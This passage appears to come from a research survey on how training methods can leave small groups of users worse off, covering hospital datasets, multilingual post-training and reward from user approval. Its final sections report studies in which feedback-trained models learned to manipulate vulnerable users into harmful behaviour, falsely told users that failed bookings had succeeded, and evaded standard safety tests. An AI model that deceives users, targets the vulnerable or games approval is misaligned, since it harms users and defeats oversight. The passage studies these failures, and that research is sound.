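With σ = 5, a group with 95 examples in a training step has a signal 19 times as large as the noise, while a group with 5 has a signal no larger than the noise. The cap on each example's pull can also affect a small group more, because examples the model gets wrong usually pull harder. If the majority's examples pull with a strength of 1 and the minority's with a strength of 10, a cap of 1 leaves the majority unaffected and removes nine tenths of the minority's influence. Including ten times as many examples from the small group in each step would raise its signal to ten times the noise.

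An experiment in the 2019 Waterbirds paper shows what can happen to rare cases when something limits how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues repeated average-loss training either with a strong penalty on large parameters or for a much shorter time. Both changes prevented the network from memorising every exception.

| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
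|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Short training run | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On CelebA, the penalty raised the average by 1 point while at least one group lost 3.3 points or more. On Waterbirds, the short run lowered the average by 3.5 points and the worst-group score by over 53. The harm depends on the task, since a shorter run slightly improved both scores on the set of sentence pairs. Compression and privacy noise limit a model in different ways, so these numbers don't directly apply to them.

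### Data from another source

More training data usually help, but data from another source can create a new shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on chest X-rays from one hospital with models trained on X-rays from that hospital and a second one. They tested both kinds of model on images from both hospitals and calculated accuracy for four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

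The study used four hospital image collections and nine labels, such as pneumonia, which gave 108 settings. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of them, or 43%, although the added images came from a hospital that was also in the test. The 43% is weak evidence by itself, because random variation between training runs would lower the score in about half of the settings even if the extra images made no difference.

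Better evidence comes from which groups gained and which lost. In one hospital's collection, 6.8% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another's. An image from the first hospital is about five times as likely to show the disease, so a model trained on both collections can improve its guesses by recognising the hospital. This shortcut helps with sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but it may cause the model to miss pneumonia in patients at the second. In 37 of the 47 settings with a fall, accuracy rose for the groups that the shortcut suits and fell for the others.

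A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Compton and colleagues trained one on an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image, and it could tell images in two of the four collections from images in the other two with 99.6% accuracy. They did not focus on average accuracy, but they cite an earlier study by Zech and colleagues in which combining two hospitals' data raised average accuracy.

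The harm tended to be greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Removing healthy patients until both hospitals had the same disease rate improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings, but only 33 of those 45 then did better than training on one hospital alone. Adding a second hospital almost always helped the worst group for enlarged hearts but often hurt it for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the model relies less on which hospital the patient came from.

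In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen ran similar experiments on hospital records. In one, they predicted which urgent-care patients would die in hospital. Adding records from planned admissions raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients and 0.1 points for Black patients.

These results can't establish that the average rose while a minority did worse, although they appear to show it. The urgent-care records include only 16 Hispanic and 17 Black patients, so a single changed prediction would move either group's accuracy by about 6 points. The overall gain is also larger than any group's gain, which is impossible if both models were tested on the same patients and every patient counted equally. Weighting each group's change by its size gives an overall gain of about 0.6 points.

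Their results from 12 intensive-care hospitals are based on more patients. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another hospital, every addition improved the overall ranking of patients by risk but worsened the ranking of Black patients. The groups that did worse made up 5% and 7% of the patients at their hospitals, or about 21 and 29 people in a test set of 400. The agreement across added hospitals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each comparison used the same baseline.

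Tan and colleagues found that whether the model predicted the right number of bad outcomes for a group mattered more to that group's results than how many of its patients were added or how similar the added hospital was. Neither adding more patients from the group nor choosing the most similar hospital reliably improved its results. Suppose that 20% of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 8%. The model must then be wrong about at least 12% of the group, even if every death it predicts is correct. Adding data from a hospital with few deaths can lower the predicted rate further, which may make predictions better for most patients and worse for a group at higher risk. Added data tended to help a minority group when it brought the predicted rate closer to the group's real one.

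### When every group can gain

According to Longpre and colleagues' formula, a developer can quadruple the number of languages a model serves without making it worse in any of them by using 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training text. Each language then has 32% less text than before, but it benefits from training on the others. The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the text.

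The same held in practice in the experiment with pixel language models, where a larger model recovered everything that the original four languages had lost. It also had the best score on all five benchmarks, ahead even of a model trained only on those four languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400 did not make a model with 3 billion parameters worse in English, as long as the amount of English text stayed the same.

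Chang and colleagues were more pessimistic, expecting that a model with enough capacity for dozens of large languages would be too big to be practical. But their models had at most 45 million parameters, and later results from models with billions of parameters suggest that each extra language needs much less added capacity than they feared.

More data can also help the worst-served group if the data don't introduce a new shortcut. In Compton and colleagues' study, adding data from a second hospital improved worst-group accuracy in 61 of the 108 settings (57%). If the first hospital had few sick patients, for example, the second could supply enough for the model to learn what the disease looks like. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the worst group gained in only 49% of settings, so part of the benefit came from having more images.

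Sarridis and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars correlated at 0.41 with the amount of training data and only 0.05 with the number of parameters. More data went with better results about equally whether or not the background and the added object matched the car, which was not true of model size. How developers selected the data seemed to matter too. Models trained on about 2 billion carefully filtered images had a mean worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered images. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the two sets of models also differed in design.

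The model with the highest ImageNet accuracy in that study, 85.0%, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% on UrbanCars and 85.8% on CelebA. Another model scored 83.1% on ImageNet, and its worst-group accuracy was 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA. Choosing the second model would lower ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points and raise worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 12.8 points.

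## Which languages and dialects lose when chat models are post-trained?

Languages share a model's limited parameters during pre-training, so learning one can make the model worse at another. Post-training may also make the model worse at some languages, because most of its examples are in English and a few other large languages. Researchers can check for this by comparing the base model, which has had only pre-training, with the finished assistant, just as they would compare an old version of a model with a new one.

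*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) makes this comparison in 101 languages for six families of open models: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and Cohere's TinyAya. Its test, MultiBLiMP, consists of 121,305 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". In the main version of the test, a model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

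The researchers sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The top tier contains English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Russian and Spanish. The bottom tier has 36 languages, including Wolof and Bhojpuri.

Post-training did more damage in the bottom tier. For the Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, the post-trained version failed on 8.0% of the top-tier pairs that the base model had got right, and on 25.4% of those in the bottom tier. Across all languages, 14.5% of pairs went from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right, or five losses for every gain. Losses outnumbered gains in the largest model of every family, though in Qwen 3.5 the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.

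Some of these losses are lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat. If both versions guessed at random in some language, half of the old version's correct answers would turn into errors even though the model had lost no ability. The base model does little better than guess in many bottom-tier languages, so the 25.4% overstates the damage in that tier.

To allow for this, Chen and Jumelet compared pairs on which the base model had the same margin. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma 4, the median margin was 8.0 (a ratio of about 3,000) for the pairs the post-trained version kept and 5.0 (about 150) for those it lost. So post-training mainly damaged what the base model had learned weakly. But at equal margins, and after adjusting for several features of the sentences, the odds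 of a loss were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top one, depending on the model family. If the top tier lost 5% of its pairs, for example, the bottom tier would lose 11% to 18%.

Losses were also larger for rare grammatical forms. Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of the pairs that tested the dual, a form some languages use for exactly two people or things, compared with 11.7% of those that tested the third person.

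### Why similar falls can hide unequal losses

The accuracy figures for Gemma 4 seem to contradict this, since accuracy fell about as much in the bottom tier as in the top one.

| | Bottom tier | Third tier | Second tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 36 | 20 | 38 | 7 |
| Base model | 68.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Post-trained model | 61.1% | 77.0% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Fall in points | 7.5 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
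| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 40% | 29% | 23% | 14% |

Suppose that a model can tell which sentence is right in a fraction k of the pairs and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2.

By this formula, Gemma 4's k fell from 0.98 to 0.84 in the top tier and from 0.37 to 0.22 in the bottom tier. The model lost about 14 or 15 pairs in every 100 in both tiers, but this was one seventh of what it could do before in the top tier and two fifths in the bottom tier. Also, because guessing scores about 50%, post-training can remove everything the model had learned in a language where the base model scores 52% and lower the score by only 2 points.

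Chen and Jumelet therefore divide each fall by the base model's lead over chance:

(base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 0.5).

The measure is very sensitive to noise when the lead is small. The analysis excludes languages in which the base model scored 50% or less.

By this measure, the average loss across languages was 30.9% for Gemma 4 but 1.4% for TinyAya, a much smaller model designed for many languages. TinyAya's accuracy fell by 0.3 points in the bottom tier and 4.4 points in the top tier. Post-training therefore doesn't have to cause heavy losses in small languages. The developers have not disclosed their procedures, so outsiders can't tell what caused the difference.

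### What the grammar test leaves out

The average over languages on MultiBLiMP fell too, from 85.6% to 76.1% for Gemma 4, so these results don't show an average rising while a minority loses. Post-training improves skills such as following instructions, which MultiBLiMP doesn't measure. A Wolof speaker may well find the assistant more useful than the base model even if its grammar is worse.

The bottom tier also represents AI users poorly. More than 60% of its sentence pairs come from historical languages such as Hittite, Gothic, Church Slavonic and Classical Armenian. Some living languages have very few pairs; Gujarati, in the third tier, has seven.

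Another problem is that the base models received the sentences as plain text, while the post-trained models received them inside a chat template, the set of markers that shows where a message begins and ends. A bare sentence is an odd chat message, which may have lowered the post-trained models' scores. The format might also explain why post-training appeared to improve the average in four of the 23 models tested, all from the two Qwen families.

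A second version of the test asks the model outright which of the two sentences is correct. This is closer to how people use an assistant, though the chat template still differs. The published figures imply the following accuracies for Gemma 4:

| | Bottom tier | Third tier | Second tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.2% | 84.5% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| Post-trained model | 65.3% | 81.3% | 96.1% | 98.4% |

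On this version, the 45 languages with the most text lost almost nothing, while the other 56 lost 3 to 4 points on average. These losses are much smaller than before, but they are probably the better evidence of unequal harm, because a format that was merely hard for the assistant to process should have lowered its scores in English and Russian too.

### Dialects and missing languages

An older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), found that most groups gained from post-training, though by different amounts. It examined nine 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. To test dialects, it used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The model read the conversation up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

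The base models got only about 5% to 8% right for each group. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, then raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Accuracy rose for all three groups, so speakers of Nigerian and Indian English gained less but did not do worse. The small initial gap may not mean that the base models understood the dialects equally well, because models that fail more than 90% of the time for every group can't show much difference between them.

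Ryan and colleagues also tested nine languages. In multiple-choice reading comprehension, scores did not fall significantly in any language. When the models had to find the answer in a passage, two of the four finished assistants improved in most languages, but another, Zephyr, got significantly worse in six of the nine. Bengali was the only language in which all four did worse, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

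The training data may explain these results. Tülu, one of the assistants that improved in most languages, was trained on examples that were about 13% non-English, although its developers meant it to be an English model. Only 71 of its more than a million examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English and included no Bengali. This fits the idea that models get worse in a language when post-training leaves it out, but the study did not test this by adding Bengali examples and retraining.

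Post-training also moved the models' answers to 245 survey questions closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Australia, Brazil or Germany. The measure is the difference between a model's similarity to American opinion and its similarity to opinion in the other country, so the shift doesn't show that agreement with Nigerians fell.

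Preference training, the part of post-training that uses judgements about which of two answers is better, had little effect on the dialect results. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied its effect on attitudes towards speakers of African American English. They gave models the same message in African American English and in standard American English, then compared how probable the model found various descriptions of the writer, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For a trait t, the score is the average over all messages of

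log [p(t | African American English) / p(t | standard English)].

A score above zero means that the model associates the trait more with African American English.

Before preference training, the smallest Llama 3 model associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues then trained it to be helpful and harmless with three methods, DPO, ORPO and RLOO. None of them changed this pattern much, and translating the training examples into African American English didn't remove it. The study doesn't show that preference training made the existing bias worse, and it measured the model's attitudes towards speakers, not the quality of the answers they receive.

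### Right answers in the wrong language

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working may be in a language the user can't read. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models 70 competition mathematics problems in eleven languages, with 16 attempts at each. They counted a solution as delivered if the answer was right, the visible reasoning was in the language of the question, and the model finished without getting stuck in a loop or running out of space.

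In English, both models delivered a solution to 92.9% of the problems in at least one attempt. The average for the other ten languages was 17.9% for the model with 4 billion parameters and 15.4% for the one with 8 billion. The smaller model delivered solutions to 91.4% of the problems in Chinese and 85.7% in Russian, but 1.4% in Spanish and none in Arabic, French, Icelandic, Swahili, Swedish, Tamil or Urdu.

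Lack of mathematical ability explains little of this in the larger languages. The smaller model found the right answer to 92.9% of the problems in French and 91.4% in Arabic, but it reasoned in English. In Swahili it solved only 54.3%, so Swahili speakers got more wrong answers as well as reasoning in English. When the researchers posed a problem in English and told the model to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, it never did.

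These figures describe a gap in released models, but they don't show that post-training caused it, because the audit did not include the base models. Li and colleagues then trained the smaller model further and measured what each step changed. The table gives averages for Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

| | Right answer, single attempt | Reasoning in the right language | Unfinished | Delivered within 16 attempts |
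|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 35.7% |
| After supervised training in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 84.6% |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Or rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 81.7% |

Supervised training on about 43,000 worked solutions fixed the language problem, but accuracy fell by 15 points and many non-English answers ended in loops. In English, the share of unfinished answers fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. Training on English solutions alone lowered English accuracy by about as much, so mixing languages didn't cause the loss. Li and colleagues suspect that the new examples overwrote some of the extensive mathematical training that Alibaba had already given the model.

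The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to this model. Write C for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ for the degree to which the reasoning is in the right language, from 0 to 1. They used three rewards:

- correctness only: C
- additive: 0.7C + 0.3ℓ
- gated: C × (0.7 + 0.3ℓ)

With the correctness-only reward, the average reward rose during training, accuracy on the test hardly changed and the loops almost disappeared. But the model went back to English, and the share of problems it answered in the five other languages fell from 84.6% to 15.4%. Neither the reward nor an accuracy score would measure this loss. The model had improved for someone who only needs the final number, because it finished far more often, but it had become nearly useless for a student who wanted to follow the solution in Arabic.

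The additive reward gives 0.3 for a wrong answer in the right language. During this phase, between 44% and 82% of all the reward came from wrong answers. The researchers therefore continued with the gated reward, which gives nothing for a wrong answer, and the final model could still respond in the right language and finish its answers.

Even this repair may have hurt some users. The released model already reasoned in Chinese and Russian almost every time, so speakers of those languages had little to gain. If their single-attempt accuracy fell as much as the average did, they lost about 16 points. The evidence covers only one model family and 70 problems, with one training run for each method.

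Rewarding only correctness doesn't always push a model back to English. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 mostly Greek examples. Before this training, the models had not reasoned in Greek in any of 1,000 cases, even when the question was in Greek. After supervised training, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, and their general ability in Greek and English changed by at most a few points. One model then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy, and it still used the language of the question 98.2% of the time. The two studies differ in models, languages and length of training, so it isn't clear why one model switched back to English and the other didn't.

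Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that accuracy was a poor guide to the effect of a training method. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimate that reliably detecting their largest difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each method. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a method harms a language in general, but it matters less to people who use a particular release, because they get the model from that one run.

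### When English loses

Post-training can make a model worse in English. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to pass Spanish requests, such as booking a flight, on to other software. Before this training, the model often chose the right program but filled in the details in English. Supervised training on Spanish examples raised the share of fully correct requests from 32% to 67%.

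They then checked whether the model could still do school mathematics:

| | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Bengali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8% | 75.2% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 50.4% | 67.2% |
| After supervised training | 62.2% | 76.8% | 75.6% | 57.2% | 51.6% | 64.7% |
| After reinforcement learning instead | 70.4% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 64.4% | 49.2% | 66.8% |

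The English score fell by 8.6 points, while the Spanish and Bengali scores rose slightly. The test has only 250 questions per language, so the changes in the languages other than English could easily be noise. If the two English scores are treated as separate samples, they differ by about twice the standard error, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five languages. A paired comparison might give a clearer answer.

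Reinforcement learning on the same Spanish task left English almost unchanged, but it raised the share of correct requests to only 55%. A developer who looked only at the Spanish task would choose supervised training and could miss the decline for English speakers. The drop in the average mathematics score would be some warning, but it was only 2.5 points.

In other experiments, nearly every language gained. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 training runs on base models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model was trained either to solve mathematics problems or to use software, with examples in up to ten languages. Every language in a mix had the same number of examples, and these were translations of one another, so adding a language did not reduce the number of English examples.

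Adding one other language to English-only training improved the English results in 75% of cases, with a median gain of 3.4 points in mathematics and 0.9 points in software use. The added language gained 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in software use. Even languages that were in neither version of the training data usually improved. As the researchers added more languages, small languages kept gaining, while large languages levelled off but did not decline.

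A mix of two languages contains twice as many examples as English alone, so extra training might explain part of the benefit. Dhaliwal and colleagues tried to limit this by training every model until it stopped improving. They also cite earlier studies in which other languages replaced part of the English data, and English performance sometimes fell. A developer who can use only a fixed number of examples may therefore face a trade-off between English and other languages that did not arise in these experiments.

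A single model could show both these gains and the losses that Chen and Jumelet measured. Dhaliwal's team tested the skills they had just trained, and most of the languages they tested were in the training data. MultiBLiMP tests a skill that post-training doesn't target, and many of its languages are probably never included in post-training.

### From one release to the next

Most users never use the base model and only move from one finished assistant to the next. Comparing training stages doesn't show whether a new release is worse in their language. OpenAI's scores for GPT-5-thinking and o3, described earlier, are one published comparison of releases by language, and the differences were small.

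Chen and Jumelet's figures also allow a comparison between the largest post-trained Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models, which have 27 and 31 billion parameters.

| | Bottom tier | Third tier | Second tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by probability, Gemma 3 | 61.7% | 81.2% | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| Scored by probability, Gemma 4 | 61.1% | 77.0% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Asked outright, Gemma 3 | 57.0% | 71.8% | 88.1% | 91.3% |
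| Asked outright, Gemma 4 | 65.3% | 81.3% | 96.1% | 98.4% |

The newer release is worse in every tier when judged by the probabilities it assigns to sentences, but 7 to 9.5 points better in every tier when asked which sentence is correct. A person who asks an assistant to check a sentence would therefore benefit from the upgrade. Neither version of the test measures whether the newer model makes more mistakes in its own writing.

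Over a longer period, languages with little web text have gained the most. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three other models judged how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the oldest and newest models, scores trended up from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little web text, such as Fijian and Kinyarwanda, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the largest languages, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34.

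Burkert and colleagues point out that these trends come from comparing models from many developers and don't follow any single system, so they can't show whether a particular update hurt a language.

It is hard to tell whether a single update made a model worse in a single language, because the tests are small. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) used a test of everyday reasoning with 100 questions per language. Igbo scores moved by up to 16 points between consecutive saved copies of a model during training, and Yoruba scores by up to 10. German scores, which came from larger tests, moved by about 1 point.

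## Can training on user approval harm a small group of users?

Post-training usually rewards answers that paid raters or a chatbot's own users approve of. This can harm a small group of users in two ways. If the model gives everyone the same kind of answer, the majority's approval can outweigh the harm to the group. If the model can tell users apart, it may learn to give the group different answers, which they approve of but which harm them.

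Suppose a new style of answer raises the reward by 0.10 for 98% of users and lowers it by 2 for the other 2%. The mean reward rises by 0.98 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.058, so training favours the new style.

Even a small advantage in mean reward can change most of a model's answers. Developers usually penalise large departures from the starting model while they train for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of such training:

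new probability of answer y to prompt x = old probability × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Suppose the prompt doesn't reveal the user's group, and the starting model uses the new style half the time. If β is 50, the odds of the new style rise by a factor of e^2.9, or about 18. The model then uses the new style in 95% of its answers to both the majority and the minority.

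### Ratings that don't record who gave them

This example assumes that the reward measures how much each person gains or loses. In practice, developers often show raters two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the reward that the model learns for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when the choices depend on something the reward model can't see, such as the rater's income. They call this hidden context.

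If everyone in the example votes for the style that suits them, the new style wins 98% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores it ln(98/2), or 3.9 points, above the old one. This gap is the same whether the minority loses 2 points or 200, because votes don't measure the size of a gain or loss. If the minority lost 10 points, the new style would lower the true average by 0.10, but the reward model would still score it higher. Training on pooled votes can therefore harm a minority more than training on the true average would.

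Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of answers and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

One hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points. But when users compare responses with and without it, 80% prefer the one without, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

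Fitting the reward model better can't solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Comparisons do give the correct ranking under certain conditions, chiefly that people's valuations vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. A minority with a strong need for one kind of answer violates this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against giving the strongest preferences too much weight, since a small group may want something dangerous.

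They propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters may disagree. In a test, they mixed ratings of how helpful answers were with ratings of how harmless they were. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for the mixture. This shows that the method can detect conflicting instructions to raters. They did not test whether it can detect a 2% minority of users.

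### Popular items for people who don't like them

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube, can fail a minority even if they record how strongly each person likes each item. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses a recommender that fills in a large table of users' ratings of items from limited information by keeping only the few strongest patterns of taste. A pattern's strength, its singular value, depends on how many people share the taste and how highly they rate the items.

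Suppose that 98 users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and that 2 users do the opposite. These two rating patterns have strengths of √98, or about 9.9, and √2, or about 1.4. A recommender that discards patterns with a strength of 5 or less keeps only the first, so it estimates ratings of 0 for both books for the 2 minority users. It still recommends the other 98 users their favourite, but if it breaks ties by popularity, it recommends the 2 users the book they don't like.

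Fedorova and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two groups like entirely different items and the cut-off falls between the strengths of their patterns. They extend the analysis to groups whose tastes partly overlap. Unlike in the voting example, strong feelings can help the minority. If the 2 minority users gave the niche book a rating of 4, their pattern would have a strength of 5.7 and the recommender would keep that pattern.

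The theorem describes a gap under one version of a recommender. But an update could cause a loss in the same way if the old version kept both patterns and a new version that uses less compute dropped the weaker one.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on real data by training a small language model on reading histories from the website Goodreads. For each reader, the model had to pick the two books out of four that the reader had added to their shelf. It got at least one right for 98.8% of readers, compared with 83% for random guessing. They then looked at ten little-read authors whose books the model rarely recommended over popular ones. When readers had chosen a book by one of these authors, the model picked it between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author. For eight of the ten, it did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

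There were only 10 to 26 such readers per author, and the researchers chose the authors because the model did badly on them, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. But the model had every reader's history and still favoured popular books, so information about a user doesn't guarantee that a model will serve that user well. The researchers repaired the damage by altering the training data so that many fans of popular books also added the neglected ones. The model then picked the neglected books at least 90% of the time, and its overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

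### Targeting the vulnerable 2%

If the college chatbot knew a student's income, it could learn to mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it. A model that can tell users apart in this way could also learn to harm only some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation by predicting how satisfied the user would be. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on both using KTO, a method that doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then collected new conversations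 with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant, it learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the software had returned an error, because users told about the error tended to give poor ratings.

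The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic. In the most extreme version, 98% of users rewarded sound advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Short background descriptions portrayed the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and behaved properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues report that this also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

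Being few did not protect the vulnerable users. To see why, suppose, as a simplification, that each user gives a reward of 1 for the kind of answer they like and 0 for the other kind.

| | Reward from 98% of users | Reward from 2% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Answer depends on the user | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

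A model that can't tell users apart should give everyone sound advice, because the majority's votes outweigh those of the vulnerable users, who ask for encouragement that would harm them. A model that can tell them apart gains another 0.02 by encouraging the vulnerable users, without losing anything on the rest. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the new probabilities for a prompt depend on the rewards for that prompt and not on how common it is. A smaller group supplies fewer training examples, which could slow the learning, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as they made the group smaller.

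Reporting the reward separately for each group would not reveal this harm, because the vulnerable users give higher ratings than before. It would reveal the harm in the earlier example of the new style, where the minority's reward falls by 2. To find targeted harm, a developer needs a measure other than approval, such as whether the advice is safe.

### Why the usual tests showed little

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. Even a test with real users could miss this behaviour, since a random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users.

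Scores on the test questions often hardly changed even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm, so missing cues can't be the whole explanation. These models behaved badly in conversations like those in training, which differed from the test questions. Other language models could recognise the worst of these conversations as harmful, but they often missed subtler manipulation. Only the developer can run this kind of review, because it needs conversations like those used in training.

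Adding standard safety examples to the training data did not help much in the therapy scenario, even when they made up 75% of it. The added examples did improve the model's test scores, which made it look safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about errors but learned to talk people out of booking.

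### How much can simulated users show?

Language models played all the users in these experiments and invented their traits, and the descriptions often made vulnerability easy to spot. The researchers also chose situations where they expected trouble. In one, a user who tries something harmful then has a good experience and gives the chatbot higher ratings, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does in real products.

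Williams and colleagues reply that a model could learn to find the users who reward harmful answers, even if only a small fraction of real users do so. The researchers also saw harmful behaviour increase in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to Llama 3 8B. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

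Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. This supports the claim that real feedback can reward deception. It is weaker evidence for targeting because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

### Training on real reactions

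*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model using the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tested a baseline that ignored hearts, a moderate version, and an aggressive version that gave hearts three times as much weight as the moderate one. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

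Of the two versions trained on hearts, the aggressive one received 28% more hearts than the baseline and the moderate one 9.7% more, but their helpfulness scores fell by 16% and 4% respectively. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the models learned to say goodbye more often. In the aggressive version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

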